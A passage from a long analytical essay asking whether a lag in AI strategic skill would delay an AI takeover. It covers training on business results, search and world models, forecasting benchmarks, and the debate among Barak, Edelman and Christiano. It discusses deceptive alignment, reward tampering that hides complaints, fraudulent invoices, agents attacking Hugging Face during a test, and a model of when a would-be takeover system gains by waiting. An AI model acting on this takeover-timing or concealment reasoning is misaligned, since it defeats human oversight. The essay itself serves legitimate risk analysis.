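These businesses ran on general-purpose models, which mostly failed at remembering things, managing stock and staying firm with customers. Such weaknesses can ruin a business before anyone can tell whether its strategy was good. People also made some of the most important strategic choices. Andon Labs had decided to open a shop in an expensive district before Luna took charge, and its founders told reporters that they didn't expect much profit. A human manager might have lost money there too. Bottleneck Labs' trial lasted three days, which is far too short to build most honest businesses, so it mainly tested how models act under time pressure.

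### From sales records to a better model

To train a model on a shop's results, developers would need to record what information the model had at each decision, what it did, and how the shop performed afterwards. They could then use these records for reinforcement learning and put the updated model in charge of the shop.

Records alone can mislead a model. If Luna cut prices whenever sales were weak, low prices would appear in the records alongside low sales, and a model might learn that discounts drive customers away. Developers can avoid this by randomly choosing which shops cut prices, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average. The average difference in results between the groups then measures the effect of that one decision, whatever else the shops did, which also helps with credit assignment.

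Cursor, which makes programming software, described a working system for learning from live use in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. To explain its reward, Cursor gave an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a programmer accepts with probability *p*, making the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

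so the model should stay silent unless *p* exceeds 25%. Cursor retrained the model's weights on users' responses and released new versions several times a day. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This worked because the model handled over 400 million requests a day and users responded within seconds. A shop with quarterly accounts would take three months to produce the data for one update.

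Goodhart's law still applies when feedback comes from real users, so training on that feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

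Profit depends less on opinion, but it can reward fraud. If a stranger had paid even one of Qwen's 50 invoices, at the average of $247, it would have earned more than anything else the seven models tried. Training on revenue would then have made such invoices more common. Developers could penalize dishonest conduct, but only if they detected it, and Bottleneck Labs intervened after recipients complained.

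### What could ten thousand shops teach?

A company that put copies of one AI system in charge of 10,000 small shops would get 40,000 sets of quarterly results a year. At Andon Market's rate, rent alone would be $900 million a year, but the company could avoid this by managing shops for their owners. Andon Labs is starting to let other people put its agents in charge of their businesses, and Reed thinks AI companies may take over whole lines of business to get this kind of data.

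The 40,000 results aren't independent, because a recession or a jump in coffee prices affects many shops at once. If the results of any two shops have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* shops provide as much information about average performance as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 10,000 shops and a correlation of only 0.05, this is 10,000/500.95, or about 20. The first 200 shops already provide the equivalent of 18, so the other 9,800 add almost nothing. Even if the shocks in different quarters are unrelated, a year's results are worth about 80 independent ones.

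The company can learn far more from randomised comparisons within the same market, because a shock that affects both groups equally cancels out. Suppose a shop's quarterly profit has a standard deviation of $10,000. The average across all the shops then has a standard error of about $2,240 as an estimate of their normal profit. If a random half of the shops try a new way of ordering stock, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of only

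$10,000 × √(2 × 0.95 / 5,000) ≈ $195

The comparison that needed 1,565 ventures for each method would use less than a third of the shops for three months. So premise 3, that real feedback on strategy is slow, scarce and noisy, would be false for decisions that small businesses make often and that show results within months.

Shocks don't cancel if they affect the two groups differently. Keeping a large inventory may be profitable during a boom and lose money in a recession, and in any one quarter all 10,000 shops are in much the same economy. The company would get a precise answer about that quarter, but it would need years to learn how the answer changes with economic conditions.

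The shops may also affect one another. Suppose one of two neighbouring cafés cuts its prices and gains 100 customers, 60 of them from the other. The difference between the cafés is then 160 customers, although the price cut brought in only 40 new ones. If both cut prices, neither would gain those 60. The company could instead assign whole towns to each policy, but if its 10,000 shops were spread over 500 towns, it would have only 500 units to compare.

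Running more shops doesn't make slow results arrive sooner either. If all of them tried five-year plans, the company would get 10,000 results, but only after five years.

### Decisions that stay rare

Running small shops would give little practice at some of the largest strategic decisions. If one shop in a thousand considered a merger each year, the company would see ten cases a year. At that rate, it would take 313 years to collect the 3,130 cases needed to compare two merger policies. The company could detect a very large difference between the policies sooner, but it might not learn much about mergers between multinationals from mergers between corner shops.

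Examples of wars and financial crises are scarce for a different reason: each one affects all the shops together. A pandemic that closed 10,000 shops would still be only one example of a pandemic. The company could randomly assign responses to shops, such as cutting staff in some and starting deliveries in others, and find out which worked best in that pandemic. Nobody can run a similar experiment on governments by choosing at random which ones go to war.

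## Can search and predictive models replace trained strategic skill?

Mergers and wars are too rare for a system to learn about them by trial and error. When such a decision arises, the system might still work out what to do by predicting where each option leads and choosing the best. Researchers call this search, and it requires a world model, which is a learned or hand-coded predictor of what follows from an action. If search worked well enough, premise 2 would be false in its substantive form. The system would need feedback on its predictions, which is much easier to get than feedback on strategic decisions.

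### How much strength comes from thinking during play?

The coffee-machine firm's directors could search by hand. They would list some options, predict how the rival would answer each one, estimate the value of the resulting position, and pick the option with the highest estimated value. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned without human games, searched the same way, repeating four steps 1,600 times per move during training.

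1. It followed promising moves from the current position until it reached a position it hadn't examined.
2. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from there and gave each possible next move a probability.
3. It updated the average value of every move along the path.
4. After the last repetition, it chose a move, favouring those it had examined most often.

In step 1, the program picked the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the move's average value so far, and *U* is a bonus proportional to

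*P* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is how often the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.6 that the search has tried 29 times gets a bonus of 0.02, while an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.1. The search therefore starts with moves that look natural but eventually checks some that don't.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, measured how much search adds to a trained network's playing strength. The network alone, playing its most probable move without looking ahead, had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the rating rose to 5,185, a difference that would leave the network alone with almost no chance of beating the version with search.

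The 2,130 points measure how much search added to a trained network, so they don't show how well search would work without one. Training and search also depended on each other. Over 29 million games of self-play, the network learned to predict the moves that its own search preferred, so even its rating without search was due in large part to earlier searches.

*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) makes a similar comparison in poker, using the program Libratus. Libratus had a precomputed strategy for a simplified version of the game, and during play it used search to work out a more detailed strategy for the later rounds of each hand. Against the best earlier poker program, the precomputed strategy alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With search, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of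 28. It then beat four top professionals by 147. Brown (2026) says in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, that a program from the same university had lost to professionals by 91 two years earlier. He recalls that the annual contest between poker programs had by then become a competition to build larger models.

Hidden cards make search riskier, because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. Some poker programs before Libratus assumed during search that the opponent would keep to a predicted strategy. In one small test game, searching this way made a program almost ten times as exploitable as not searching. Libratus mostly used a safer method, which looks for a plan that leaves the opponent no better off whatever they do. In the small test games, safe search always cut exploitability by more than a factor of four. A firm that plans its market entry around a rival's usual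 behaviour takes the same risk as the earlier poker programs.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) shows how much the benefit of search can depend on knowing the opponent. Its program plays a card game in which each side has a hidden deck, and searches over complete plans for a turn. Against a strong program that doesn't search, it won 50.5% of games when it treated all possible decks as equally likely, 56.6% when it had a better guess at the opponent's deck, and 59.6% when it knew the exact deck. Searching further ahead didn't help.

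Search can't make up for a bad estimate of what a position is worth. *DeepStack*, another poker program, stops its search partway through a hand and uses a value function from there. *DeepStack* (2017) proves that the resulting strategy's exploitability is below

*k*₁*ε* + *k*₂/√*T*

where *ε* is the largest error in the value function, *T* is the number of rounds of calculation, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants for the game. Thinking four times as long halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Only a better value function reduces *ε*, and in these games the value function comes from training. In small games, *Student of Games* (2021) found that more training and more search each reduced exploitability. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) found that searching two moves ahead beat searching one, but that a third made little difference.

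A program also loses what it works out during a game unless developers use it for training, as Molfetta and colleagues did when they taught language models from search. The program in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adjusts its network while it plays, then resets it after each game. Nobody yet knows how to keep the changes without damaging the rest of the program's strategy.

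Language models now do something similar when they write out long reasoning before answering. Brown, who works at OpenAI, says that its o1 model reasoned for seconds and o3 for minutes, and that systems built around today's models run for days or weeks. More computation doesn't help indefinitely if nothing checks the answers. When an older model, Minerva, answered each mathematics problem many times and its most common answer was taken as final, its score rose from 33.6% to 50.3%, but stopped improving before 100 attempts. Brown also warns that safety tests usually use less than $100 of computation, while a government could spend $10 million. A test of strategic skill on the smaller budget might therefore miss much of what the same model could do with the larger one.

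### MuZero and models that predict only what matters

AlphaGo Zero knew the rules of Go, but nobody can give a system the rules of a market. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which learns its own model from experience. It first turns what it observes into a list of numbers, *s*⁰. For each imagined action *a*^*k*, it then calculates

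(*r*^*k*, *s*^*k*) = *g*(*s*^(*k*−1), *a*^*k*)  and  (*p*^*k*, *v*^*k*) = *f*(*s*^*k*)

Here *r*^*k* is the predicted reward, *v*^*k* the predicted value of the new position, and *p*^*k* the probabilities of the next actions. To train the model, the software takes five consecutive actions from a real game, feeds them through *g*, and adjusts the model until its predictions fit what happened in the game and the search's ranking of actions.

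The model's internal state, *s*^*k*, doesn't have to describe the board. A market model built this way wouldn't have to predict what a rival's managers say at meetings, only what affects the firm's profit and its next choices. Such a model is much easier to learn than one that predicts everything.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, although AlphaZero had the exact rules. Its model also worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than those in its training. Search helped much less in Atari video games, where the gains were small and levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model was less accurate there. They also say their method doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

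A learned model can make each episode more useful for training. One version of MuZero searched old games again with its latest network, which produced new training targets without new play. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier method. But 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play, with a score after every episode, and a firm has far less experience of entering markets.

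*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately MuZero's model evaluates ways of playing other than its own, using three simple environments in which the same actions always have the same results. The model's predictions became less accurate as the play being evaluated differed more from the play that produced its training data. This limited how much planning could improve on MuZero's existing play. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours moves to which its network already gives a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. Simulated markets built from sales records have the same weakness when a firm tries a price that nobody has charged.

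### How prediction errors add up

Prediction errors compound just as mistakes in carrying out a plan do. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a 50-step forecast has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout. But a plan can survive a mistake about one detail, so this is too strict a test. The simulation lemma, which comes from work by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, measures the error in a plan's value instead. Suppose a plan has *T* steps, each earning between 0 and 1, and the model knows what each situation earns. Suppose also that the probability it gives to any event at the next step is never off by more than *ε*. If *V* is the total that the plan would really earn on average and *V̂* is the total the model predicts, then

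|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *ε* *T*(*T* − 1)/2

Prediction errors can be larger for longer plans because, at each step, the model has up to a chance *ε* of diverging from reality, after which every remaining reward may be wrong. With *ε* = 0.02, the error in the predicted total reward is at most 0.2 out of a possible 5 for a five-step plan, but it can reach 24.5 out of 50 for a fifty-step plan. The plan with the highest predicted total can fall short of the best plan by up to twice this error, because the prediction may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. These are worst cases, but search makes bad cases more likely by favouring plans whose rewards the model overestimates.

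Replanning after each observation helps a great deal. By the 41st step of a fixed 50-step plan, there is only about a 45% chance that a firm is in the situation it predicted. Checking the market before every step lets the firm plan from its actual situation instead. *DeepStack* replans at every decision, computing a new strategy and discarding the old one.

However, the lemma also covers plans that react to events, so observing the market later doesn't correct the model's estimate of the first move's value. If the model overestimates the value of entering a market, the firm finds out only after it has entered. Replanning therefore helps more with decisions the firm can reverse cheaply, such as prices, than with those it can't, such as building a factory. Planning five steps ahead and relying on a value function after that shortens the forecast, but any error in the value function carries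 over into the plan.

### Language models as world models

MuZero learns a separate model for every game. A language model has already learned from text about shops, elections and lawsuits, so it may be able to predict consequences in situations where it has never acted.

A language model can supply the predictive model by writing a simulator. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules and some sample games into a Python program, then ran an ordinary search over that program. They tested the resulting player on ten games, four of them newly invented, and it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. Developers can check such a program against recorded games, and it applies the same rules throughout a long forecast. But a market has no rulebook to translate, and if the model writes a false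 assumption about a rival into the program, every search will rely on it.

A language model can also predict consequences in words. *WebDreamer* (2024) is a web agent that describes the page it expects each possible click to produce, then chooses the click with the most promising description. It did better than an agent that only reacted to each page, though not as well as one that could try the clicks on the real site and go back. Predicting consequences is most useful before actions that can't be undone, such as placing an order or sending an email.

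Long forecasts were poor in early tests. In 2024, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most about 60% of the changes that actions caused in simple text games. At that rate, a ten-step forecast would be correct at every step less than 1% of the time. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained specifically to predict text environments could keep track of a situation over many steps. Their usefulness depended on the complexity of the environment and on whether the training data covered the behaviour in question. He and colleagues found much the same limit in MuZero.

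People's average reactions may be easier to predict than they seem. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, most of which tested whether a message changed people's answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and were no less accurate for experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended. This is good evidence that a language model can predict how a crowd will respond to a message, but little evidence that it can predict what a rival's managers will do, since they have months to think and a reason to do something unexpected.

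### Training on questions that events have settled

Forecasting is the part of a world model that reality checks most often. To train a forecaster, developers take a question that events have already settled, withhold all later news, and reward the model according to its Brier score. If an event has a real probability *p* and the model says *q*, its average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

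which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The model therefore does best by giving its honest estimate, and flattering a judge gains it nothing.

Newspapers report enough events to produce a huge number of such questions without a simulator. This feedback about the real world is fast, plentiful and verifiable, so premise 3 is false for the predictions that a strategy depends on, at least those whose outcomes are known within months. Developers could even train five-year forecasting without waiting five years, by using old questions and a model whose training text ends before the answers were known. But, as with the 10,000 shops, the same recessions and crises affect all the questions about one period.

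When forecasting questions are about past events, it is hard to keep the answers from the model. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenForecaster, a system trained on forecasting questions, uses a fixed archive of old news to reduce the risk that later articles reveal what happened. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered the score of a football match it was about to bet on, but then used a statistical model's recommendation instead. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem.

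ForecastBench scores forecasts on such questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. It projected that models would catch up around late 2026. An AI system also reportedly won a Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, in 2026. Winning one tournament takes some luck, and the questions mostly cover the next few months. Even so, AI forecasters now seem close to the best people at short-range questions, whereas a shortage of strategic feedback would suggest that they were far behind.

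### Why the models in KellyBench lost money

Someone with good forecasts still has to decide how to use them. KellyBench tests this by having a model bet on a full season of English Premier League football. Before each day's matches, the model sees real bookmakers' odds, can update its statistical models, and places its bets. Afterward, it receives the results and new data on the players. Its reward is the change in the logarithm of its money, so the rewards add up to its log growth over the season.

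The name comes from John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 how much to stake. If a bet wins *r* pounds for every pound staked and has a probability *p* of winning, the fraction of one's money that maximises long-run growth is

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

Suppose *r* = 1 and the real probability of winning is 50%, but the bettor believes it is 60%. Under the formula, they stake 20% of their money each time. After 50 wins and 50 losses, they have 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%, of their starting money. With the same wrong forecast, they would still have 88% if they had allowed for error by staking a quarter as much, as cautious professionals do.

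With fair odds, a bettor who follows Kelly's rule grows their money at an average rate of

*D*(*p*\*, *q*) − *D*(*p*\*, *p*)

where *p*\* is the true set of probabilities, *q* the market's, *p* the bettor's, and *D* a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. Accuracy alone therefore earns nothing. The bettor has to be more accurate than the market, and KellyBench's odds also include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%.

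Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the 2023–24 season five times and compared the models with two people and an old statistical method.

| Bettor | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 202 |
| Dixon-Coles, a statistical model from 1997 | −15.4% | 249 |
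| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 178 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money. Poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses. Every model's probabilities were less accurate on average than the market's for the bets it placed. Poor bet sizing made the losses worse. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version of Kelly's formula but never used it, and ended one run by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In the simulated companies, models also failed to act on what they knew.

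Few of the models revised their plans well. Runs that kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, while those that never adapted lost 70.0%, although the stronger models also adapted more. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the market and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. That was a good strategic decision, like a company choosing not to compete with an incumbent that is too strong.

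Specialists from betting funds helped write a 52-point checklist of good practice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5% on it, more than any other model. Giving the model more than 30 research papers didn't help, but when Grady and colleagues gave it the checklist, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. The model could evidently carry out much of a better strategy once people had described it.

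The Premier League betting market is one of the hardest to beat, and one season is a small sample. The successful human's own model estimated a 38% chance of losing money. All five AI models now have stronger successors, which may do better. But the test is easier than strategy in one important respect, because the bets don't affect the matches or the odds, whereas a real fund that bets heavily moves the odds against itself.

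### Do good forecasts make good strategy?

A forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone who uses it to decide what to do. Suppose entering a foreign market succeeds 70% of the time in a boom and 30% in a recession, and firms enter only in booms. A well-trained forecaster will give the next firm to enter a 70% chance of success, because that forecast has the best expected Brier score. But a director who relies on that figure to enter during a recession has only a 30% chance of success.

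The director needs to know what would happen if her firm entered the market and what would happen if it waited. The forecast for the option she rejects is never scored, so training on resolved questions doesn't correct it directly. Hewitt and colleagues could test GPT-4's predictions about messages because researchers had randomly assigned who saw which message. Firms rarely decide at random whether to enter a market, so forecasts about entry can rarely be tested this way.

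Conditional forecasts are even harder when a firm has rivals, because their behaviour depends on what they expect the firm to do. If the firm enters wherever its model predicts a weak response, the incumbent can learn to look weak and retaliate later. The poker programs dealt with this by searching for plans that work against any reply, which was possible only because the rules of poker specify every possible reply.

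Forecasts also can't make up for a poor list of options. Suppose the directors compare entering, waiting, buying a local company and staying out, and correctly forecast that staying out is best, with a profit of zero. Making capsules for the rival might have earned three million, but nobody suggested it. Language models can easily suggest many options, and search can compare more of them than any board could. But the most original options are the least like the model's training data, so its forecasts for them are probably the least reliable.

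A company that runs many shops could reduce both problems by letting the system propose its own options, forecast the result of each, and choose at random between the two it rates highest. If the forecasts are nearly equal, the company loses little by choosing at random, and the results show how well the system predicts the effects of its own actions. Over thousands of price changes and new products, this could train the kind of forecasting that strategy needs, though not for decisions as rare as mergers and wars.

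## Would a takeover need this skill, and would a lag buy time?

An AI system can't practise seizing power thousands of times, just as a government can't practise real wars. But this shortage of practice would delay a takeover only if a takeover requires better strategy than capable human groups have, which is the first premise of the argument for a delay. Some sceptics think superior strategy would give an AI system little advantage, even if developers could train AI systems in it. Others think a system could take over without superior strategy, by carrying out simple plans with superior technical skill.

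### Does intelligence help less with distant goals?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior strategy would be of limited use. They say that people can judge short-term work, such as a bridge design or a program, on its own merits, but can't judge a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They accept, for the sake of argument, that developers could build a system that plans over years, but doubt that it would have much of an advantage over people who use AI systems for short-term work. As an illustration, they imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.

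Their main reason is that large human systems behave somewhat chaotically, so small errors in a forecast grow until it is useless. If errors double every *d* months, starting with an error *k* times smaller extends the useful forecast by

*d* log₂ *k*

months. With errors that double monthly, a forecaster who starts out a thousand times more accurate sees only about ten months further. Barak and Edelman compare this to the weather, where detailed computer models do best over days to weeks, but lose their advantage over simpler methods further ahead. They expect strategy to have a similar limit, beyond which the cleverest planner does no better than someone using a rule of thumb.

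Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied that they had misapplied chaos theory. Chaos erases the effects of the starting point in systems that stay within fixed limits, but resources and technology have kept growing for a long time and are still far from their limits. For example, a firm that grows 10% a year will be 2.3 times as large after 30 years as one that started at the same size and grew 7% a year, even if nobody can predict the recessions along the way.

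Barak answered that simple rules capture such trends well and that the rest is mostly noise, which disrupts complicated rules more than simple ones. Kosoy responded that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start with the slow changes it wants and work backwards to what it should do today.

Barak's answer explains why a simple plan might beat an elaborate one, but not why people would carry out the simple plan as well as an AI system would. Chaos also harms plans fixed in advance more than plans that change with events. A skilled poker player can't foresee the next card but still wins over many hands. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strong against the idea of a system that foresees every countermove for ten years, but weaker against the idea of one that notices surprises early and revises its plans well.

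### What do executives' test scores show?

Barak and Edelman argue that leaders don't depend mainly on raw intelligence, citing data from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). The Swedish army tested about 90% of men born between 1951 and 1980, mostly at age 18. The cognitive test was scored from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation (men only) | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings, thousands of kronor |
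|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Even the chief executives of large firms average only about 0.85 standard deviations above it.

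Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, thought this was the weakest part of the essay. Firms choose chief executives for several qualities at once, which hides the value of any one of them. Suppose performance is the sum of *N* independent and equally important traits, and firms hire people whose total is three standard deviations above average. On each single trait, those people will average only

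3/√*N*

standard deviations above the mean. With 12 traits this is 0.87, almost exactly what the large firms' executives scored. Yet in this model an extra standard deviation of intelligence always improves performance by the same amount, so a moderate average score is compatible with no diminishing returns at all.

The Swedish data fit this explanation fairly well. Army psychologists also interviewed the men who scored 5 or more and rated them for leadership, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Dal Bó and colleagues found that economists and political scientists had among the lowest leadership scores of the elite groups, while chief executives and politicians had somewhat lower cognitive scores but higher leadership scores. Chief executives' cognitive scores also rise with firm size, as they would if intelligence helped. Edelman conceded that the point about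 executives might be the essay's weakest. He added that even if cleverer executives do better, short-term AI systems might give a human executive the same advantage.

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay on automating strategic analysis, estimates that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and suggests that they got their jobs by being good at many things. If so, an AI system might beat them at strategy without being extraordinary, which would lower the threshold in premise 1. But the essay guesses that improving a firm's overall strategy by 20% might raise profits by only 0.5%, because so much depends on execution and on advantages such as a monopoly. By that estimate, beating human executives at strategy wouldn't be worth much by itself.

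### How could short-term training produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from systems with only short-term goals, which would have no reason to take over and could help people resist any system that tried. Christiano agreed that AI systems would be relatively better at short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately relying on such tasks could postpone the danger. But he described two ways training could produce long-term goals anyway, neither of which requires the system to be better than people at long-range planning.

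If a company rewards a system for code that gets few complaints in its first hour of use, the system may learn to tamper with this measure by writing code that hides complaints. Weeks later, the company might find out, label those cases as failures and train the system on them. The system may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover. In the second case, the company has accidentally given the system a longer-term goal. Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of this becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

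The other is deceptive alignment, in which a system that happens to have a long-term goal may behave well during training so that training won't change the goal. It then earns the same rewards as a system that wants only to do the task, so the rewards can't separate the two. Christiano gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

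Barak replied that a company would divide the work among separate systems. One would propose a feature and name the measure it should improve, another would write the code, and a third would look for bugs. Developers could also stop training the systems on the results of live use, so that the systems would have no stake in those results. Edelman added that the essay's argument would fail only if deceptive alignment were extremely consistent, not just common.

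Christiano expected companies to divide the work in this way, and was fairly optimistic that it would keep working somewhat beyond human ability. He worried about what happens when the systems know far more than the people judging them, who would then be like laypeople settling an argument between two senior Amazon engineers. If the systems that guard against a takeover have the same faults as the system attempting it, they might join in. The human chief executive with AI engineers is in a strong position only if the engineers are reliable.

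Christiano also suspected that most long-range planning is short-range reasoning applied to long-range questions. Language models learn a lot about how events unfold over years, although their initial training rewards them only for predicting the next word. If he is right, a system could become a competent strategist with little feedback on strategy, and premise 2 would be false.

### Could a good engineer with poor strategy take over?

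In 2025, benwr, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. He finds this milestone more useful than "artificial general intelligence" because it describes the ability that could cause people to lose control. He claims that AI agents will not pose existential risks before they reach human level at strategic action, but probably will soon afterwards.

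His definition makes the first half of that claim almost automatically true. He counts an agent as superhuman only if it has the resources to compete with the strongest human groups, and his definition covers carrying out plans as well as making them. Any agent that defeated humanity would qualify, even if it won through brilliant engineering and an obvious plan. Premise 1 is a narrower claim about skill at choosing and revising plans.

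Benwr also considered whether AI systems could reach this level by improving themselves very quickly. They would have to learn about people almost entirely from records, because people react too slowly to take part in training. He thought it possible in principle, though not plausible, that this limit would keep them from becoming superhuman strategists. The concern is a milder version of Reed's argument that AI systems need practice outside the data centre.

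In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Lee (2024) gives an evolutionary reason to expect such an imbalance. Good judgement about long-term decisions helped our ancestors survive, so evolution improved it over hundreds of thousands of years. Engineering talent helped them less, because once one person invented a better spear, everyone else could copy it. People may therefore be bad at engineering compared with what is possible, as they are at mental arithmetic, and machines could overtake them at engineering before strategy. However, human judgement evolved in small groups and may be little help in managing a multinational or a modern war.

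Lee doesn't conclude that such a system would be safe. If it could build machines that copy themselves, it might be able to take over with no more strategic skill than an ordinary chatbot. It could also build a successor that was a better strategist, and might give it dangerous goals through poor judgement.

How much strategic skill an AI system would need for a takeover depends on its other advantages. Even a chess grandmaster can lose to a decent club player if the grandmaster starts without a queen. People currently control most resources, including power stations, factories and armies, so a system would need very good strategy to overcome that disadvantage. If it had much better technology than people, a crude plan could be enough.

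Speed and many copies could also replace some strategic skill. A system that works fifty times faster than its opponents can correct many of its mistakes before they respond. A million copies can each handle a local problem, as competent employees would. But all the copies may make the same mistake, such as misjudging when a government will cut the power. Working faster also doesn't correct a false belief about how people will react.

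A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that a system with no advantage at long-term planning wouldn't need to rely on planning, because it could use its technical skill to break into computer networks and copy itself widely. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, so the attack is better evidence of coordination towards a short-term, checkable goal than of strategy.

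People can make simple takeover plans less likely to work by improving security. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI systems to write far more software that is mathematically proven to meet its security requirements. Kosoy objects that such a proof holds only if its assumptions are true, so an attacker might exploit a flaw in the hardware instead. Even imperfect defences would help, because a system that can't break in has to deceive people, find allies or wait for an opportunity, all of which require more strategy. Good security therefore makes premise 1 more likely to be true and a lag in strategic competence more valuable.

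### Getting it right the first time

Even a simple takeover plan has to work the first time it is tried in the real world. Ataraxos could lose millions of Stratego games while it learned, but after a failed takeover people would probably shut the system down or retrain it. A system can practise parts of a plan, such as entering a protected network or persuading someone to transfer money, because those have clear results, but it can't practise combining them or learn from experience what governments do once they realise what is happening.

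A system trained on simulated takeovers would learn what the simulator's designers believed about governments, which is the same weakness wargames have. Defenders have no experience of a real takeover either. They can rehearse against other AI systems playing the attackers, but if developers then train those systems on the results, the systems will also learn how people respond.

The limit of one attempt applies to each system and not to the world. Suppose 20 systems, released over several years, each make a clumsy attempt with a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

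1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Takeover attempts may not be independent, because people can improve their defences after each failure. But later systems may also learn about the failures from their training data and avoid the same mistakes.

### Would clumsy attempts give a warning?

Replying to Lee, Seth Herd wrote that people might get lucky if an early system botched an attempt and alarmed them enough to prevent a second, though he thought this moderately unlikely. Whether such a warning comes depends partly on when a system decides to act. Let *p* be its chance of success today, *p*′ its chance in a year, and *s* the chance that nobody replaces or retrains it before then. If it cares only about taking over, it does better to wait when

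*s* *p*′ > *p*

Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover would rise from 30% now to 60% in a year. If it has a 90% chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 54% chance overall, so it does better to wait. If it has only a 40% chance of lasting, waiting gives it 24%, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail.

Clumsy attempts are therefore most likely from systems that expect to be replaced soon or that badly overestimate their chances. One way a lag in strategic competence could help people is by making such overestimates more likely. But a system needs only modest judgement to see that waiting is better, far less than it needs to plan a long campaign. If systems learn patience before the rest of strategy, the lag may produce few warnings, and years without an attempt would be weak evidence that none was coming.

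People also have to recognise a warning. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay worried that developers would train away each visible failure and take the improvement as proof that they had solved the problem. Edelman thought companies would respond once failures hurt their profits, as they do with dishonest employees.

### How suddenly could the lag end?

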